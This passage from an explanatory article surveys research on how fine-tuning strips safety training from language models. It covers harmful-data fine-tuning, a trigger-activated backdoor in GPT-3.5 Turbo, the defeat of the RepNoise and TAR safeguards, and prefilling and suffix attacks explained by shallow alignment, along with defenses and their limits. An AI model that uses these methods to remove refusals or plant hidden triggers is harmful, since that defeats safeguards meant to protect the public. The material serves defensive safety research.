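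Mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, helped more. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 50 did almost as well. With Alpaca, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 gave no further improvement. No mixture brought the rate back to its level before fine-tuning. A vendor can add safety examples to every fine-tuning job, but someone fine-tuning downloaded weights can leave them out.

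The vendor can also audit the finished model. To test this safeguard, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger, close enough to the original model's 1.8% to pass many audits, and 63.3% with it. A vendor can still search the uploaded data for a trigger, but a company that receives only the finished model doesn't have that data.

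These results support retesting a model after every fine-tune, even one on harmless data. Testers should use the system prompt that customers will get and compare the results with those from before fine-tuning. Retesting would have caught every increase in the table above, but it can't find a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know, or harms that the test requests don't cover.

### Newer models and fine-tuning services

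GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are long out of date, but later studies found the same effect in other models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the examples. Both models complied with substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning on either dataset, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned Llama model complied with from 73% to 82%.

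Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safety training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training or that training for helpfulness might work against it. To test whether the process of fine-tuning was itself the cause, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, which suggests that the new content or style of the answers is responsible. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss as a trade-off with limits that can be derived mathematically. Pin-Yu Chen also co-wrote the 2023 study. The Princeton group's later explanation focuses on the first few tokens of a reply.

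Another proposed cause is that some harmless examples push the model's weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by choosing the 100 examples with the least conflict. Fine-tuning on them weakened safety less than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time. Studies disagree on whether longer training does more harm to safety. The 2023 study found that harmfulness fell slightly with more passes over Alpaca, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that it rose or stayed at the higher level.

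Fine-tuning services have changed more than the underlying effect has. OpenAI's service let all the harmful examples through in 2023. By October 2025, it rejected any job with even one flagged example and audited models after training, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025). OpenAI's filters blocked the researchers' early attempts to get around them. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened uploads but Google's Vertex AI did not.

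Combining safeguards doesn't guarantee safety either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that simultaneously defeated data screening, safety examples added to the training data, a test after training and an output filter. GPT-4 is an old model, and the newest commercial models in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, such as GPT-4.1, are more than a year behind the leading ones of late 2026. It remains unclear how easily today's best models lose their refusals through a vendor's fine-tuning service.

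### Testing safeguards for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can't screen the data used to fine-tune it or audit the result. Researchers have therefore tried to train models so that their safeguards survive fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model to represent harmful material internally as something close to random noise. TAR starts in a similar way and then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, adjusting the weights so that the safeguard withstands them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to hold up under the paper's rigorous tests.

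Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), including Mittal, Henderson and researchers at Google, reran those tests on the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used only attacks that the original papers had set out to resist. The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order. When the team shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst run at two of the three settings produced a model about as harmful as one with no safeguard.

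TAR's main test uses multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The original paper reported that two of three attacks left accuracy at about that level and the third raised it to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's best result exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

The reported numbers fell within the range of the new runs, so the original results were reproducible. But a single run is weak evidence about an attacker who can try again. If an attack succeeds in 40% of runs, a researcher who runs it once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating an attack can also be cheap. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a relatively small model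 cost about $200.

Other small changes had similar effects. Replacing the original training code with a standard version made the attacks more reliable against both safeguards. TAR appeared to work partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, and ordinary techniques for stabilizing training overcame it. An early version of TAR scored near 25% on the biosecurity questions in the official format, but above 45% when the team put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but tended to refuse harmless biology questions.

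RepNoise and TAR were both meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the protected models on data that didn't contain that knowledge. After only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model's accuracy on biosecurity also recovered after training on unrelated material. Since the new data could not have taught the models this knowledge, it must still have been in them.

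Averaging results can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. TAR's paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset. An attacker needs only one that works, so the worst result matters more than the average. Qi and colleagues say weaker safeguards might still prevent accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, but they ask developers to state which changes to the weights a safeguard is meant to withstand and to test it thoroughly against those.

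*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, acknowledged that results varied greatly with the random seed. The variation also appears in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which compared RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON, on a harmfulness score where lower is better. With the first seed, RepNoise scored 15.74 and BECON 27.47. With the next two, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed below 25 both times.

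Safeguards for open-weight models also need to resist attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another safeguard, SEAM, against simple attacks of this kind. Attack success rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, with TAR resisting the attacks better than SEAM. Developers of open-weight models may not be checking for either kind of failure. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers rigorously test how dangerous their models become once the safeguards are removed.

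## Measuring how deep safety alignment goes, and deepening it

If ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, safety alignment may not have changed the model much. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, and they call this shallow safety alignment. A model with deep safety alignment could still refuse after starting a harmful reply. The paper first appeared in June 2024. ICLR (2025), a machine-learning conference, chose it as one of three Outstanding Papers from an initial pool of 36.

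### Comparing two models token by token

The measurement compares an aligned chat model with its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. Qi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had a corrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request. At every position k in an answer y to a request x, they gave both models the same preceding text and computed

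KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)),

where π stands for a model's next-token probabilities and y_<k is the answer up to that point.

The KL divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. A large divergence shows only that the two models differ, and the aligned model could be the more dangerous one, so the researchers also tested behavior.

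In one test, they made the base models begin their replies with a refusal. The table shows how often the full reply was still harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Neither base model has had safety training, but both learned from pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun. When their replies start with a five-word refusal, their rates of harmful replies fall close to those of their aligned versions, which were 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. The aligned models nearly always begin with a refusal on their own. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests.

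### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product to zero by changing only the first factor. In the extreme case, the second factor stays at 1, and the model never starts the harmful answer but always finishes it if someone else supplies the first token.

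The usual training methods do little to correct this. In instruction tuning, people write the example replies, and they don't naturally write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little to penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason for shallow alignment. They prove that if the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's prediction at that position is at most a constant times √(2ε). The later tokens of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they contribute little to training. The proof idealizes real models. In the two Llama models the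 researchers measured, the next token's probability rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

### What the shortcut explains

Several known attacks work by getting the model past the start of its reply without a refusal. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first tokens of the reply. This succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% of the time with five tokens from a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time with 40. Suffix attacks search automatically for a string that makes an agreeable opening more likely when added to a request. The search can ignore the rest of the answer because the model will fill it in. Even repeated sampling under different randomness settings can eventually produce a reply that doesn't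 start with a refusal. Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow alignment explains every vulnerability.

Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The aligned model had given compliant openings very low probabilities, so the training error and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the predictions changed most.

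Harmless data can have a similar effect. Aligned models often begin ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many datasets have no such opening. Fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, therefore also starts with large changes to the opening tokens. The harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early updates disturb refusals as a side effect. This would fit the later finding that training a model on its own answers does much less damage, since those answers keep its usual openings.

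A further set of runs supports this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum left a harmfulness rate of 23.4%. When the researchers started with very small updates and increased them over the first ten steps, a common technique called warmup, the rate was 3.8%.

### Training a model to recover

To deepen the alignment, Qi and colleagues wrote what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The training minimizes

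α · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples. The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful opening. It doesn't reward the model for producing that opening. The second term uses ordinary requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, so that the model's other behavior stays the same. The team used 256 harmful requests, set α to 0.2, and made k zero half the time and a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise.

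After this training, the model's KL divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers, and attacks succeeded less often.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
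| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Requests presented as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other sets of harmful requests. Few prefilling attacks still succeeded, which makes sense because the training examples closely resemble them. Attacks that vary the sampling settings also became much less effective. Suffix attacks still succeeded on nearly one request in five, averaged over the three most successful of ten attempts, which is a suitably harsh test.

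Training on longer harmful openings protects the model against longer openings in attacks. When the openings in training were at most five tokens long, the attack success rate was 3.0% if the attacker supplied five tokens but 41.8% if the attacker supplied 40. With training openings of up to 100 tokens, the rate was only 6.7% even when the attacker supplied 160, so the protection extended to openings longer than any in training.

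Training on recovery examples made the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five other benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, changed by at most 1.3 points. The researchers didn't have Meta's original training data, so they could only add recovery examples to a finished model. They expect it would work better to include such examples in the original safety training.

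### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The group's second remedy changes the fine-tuning procedure. If the damage happens mainly in the first few tokens, a vendor could let customers change everything else and hold those tokens close to the aligned model's predictions. For each token of a training example, let

Δ = log π_aligned(token) − log π_tuned(token),

which is negative once fine-tuning has made the token more probable than it was in the aligned model. The constrained loss is the sum over tokens of

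(2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)),

where a larger β means a tighter constraint. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight of 2σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

At the start Δ is 0 and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. Suppose training then makes a token about 20 times as probable as before, so that Δ = −3. With β = 2, the weight falls to about 0.005 and the example has almost no further effect on that token's probability. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.85. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

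| Fine-tuning data and measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary → constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, attack success | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Obedient persona, attack success | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Backdoor, attack success with trigger | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| GSM8k math problems, accuracy | 41.7% → 37.4% | 63.3% → 63.6% |

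The Llama model's gain on GSM8k, from an accuracy of 25.5% before fine-tuning, was about a quarter smaller than it would have been with ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma lost nothing. Applying the same constraint to all tokens worked worse. With β = 0.1 everywhere, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 86.2% of the time. With β = 2 everywhere, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, but the model also learned less from harmless data. It scored 42.5% on Samsum, compared with 51.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its GSM8k accuracy dropped to 2.1%.

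Warmup accounts for some of the improvement, since the constrained runs used it and the ordinary runs in the table did not. With the constrained loss but no warmup, the attack using harmful examples succeeded 29.1% of the time and the one using persona data 69.6%, because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change. Warmup alone did nothing against harmful examples (89.4%). On Samsum, however, warmup alone gave a harmfulness rate of 3.8%, close to the 3.2% for warmup and the constraint together. A vendor worried only about accidental damage might get most of the benefit from warmup.

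### Is depth enough?

Recovery training doesn't make a model safe to fine-tune. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the deepened Llama model had an attack success rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. A backdoor still worked 80.0% of the time. The constrained loss does better, but it only helps if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

Mittal told O'Regan that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defenses. Henderson described the trade-off between safety and usefulness as "a careful balancing act." According to the paper, new attacks designed around its methods may defeat them.

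Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested recovery training with much longer harmful openings. After a 500-token opening, a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the original refused at most 1.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so these figures aren't comparable with those based on GPT-4's grading. Recovery training did not make the Gemma model overcautious, as it refused 12.8% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 14.0% for the original.

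Zhang and colleagues' own defense relies on the marker tokens that chat software inserts before each reply. Refusals in safety training come right after these markers, and the researchers found that inserting the markers again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model refuse. One version of the defense inserts them at intervals in a side copy of the reply and stops the real reply if the copy turns into a refusal. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The other version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at the markers. On open models it caught nearly all harmful replies, with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. So a model can have a clear internal signal that its reply is harmful without that signal affecting its next-token predictions.

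Safety training can also become deeper without recovery examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, ordered from easy to hard. They adapted the group's depth measure, replacing KL divergence with

log π_unaligned(token) − log π_aligned(token)

for each token of an unsafe reply. Unlike KL divergence, this has a direction, and a positive value means that training made the unsafe token less likely. Over positions 20 to 100, the average rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with the ordered version. Prefilling attacks on one model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 23.5% of the time instead of 60.0%. On LLaMA-3-8B the improvement was smaller, from 41.6% to 29.1%. A model can therefore have much deeper alignment by this measure and still often fail, perhaps because making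 one harmful text less likely leaves other harmful wordings available.

Lyu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that training should aim for a model that can recover at any point in a reply, rather than for depth. They show that inserting a short harmful passage can turn a reply harmful even after a long refusal, because the model tends to continue whatever came last. Recovery examples don't cover this case because they put the harmful text at the start. Lyu and colleagues' first attempt at training models to recover at any point made them more resistant to these insertions and remained competitive against prefilling.

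### Whether users can still supply the opening

The 2024 version of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* pointed out that prefilling was possible even with a commercial model, because Anthropic let users write the start of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the feature for uses such as enforcing an output format. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefilling, according to the software maker Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). This removes the simplest way to attack those models, but suffix attacks never needed prefilling, and anyone running an open-weight model can still write the start of its replies.

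### Reasoning models

The models in the 2024 paper answer immediately, but many newer ones first write out a chain of reasoning, so a refusal no longer comes at the start of the output. Researchers disagree about where safety fails in these newer models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on several models' internal activity to predict whether they would refuse. The refusal signal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at its last few tokens, just before the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) instead found a collapse at the start of the reasoning. Its remedy acts at that point but gives limited protection against strong jailbreaks, probably because those keep the model from recognizing the request as harmful, a failure that recovery training cannot fix.

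Other researchers have adapted the group's ideas to reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before committing to a decision, and repeats the token-by-token KL measurement. The difference made by training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on that point.

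More reasoning may make a model harder to attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they used more computation for reasoning, with some important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Mittal's group tested the idea on smaller open models such as Qwen3 and found the same benefit when attackers could not see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because some attacks can extract it and models remain exposed if they call outside tools while reasoning.
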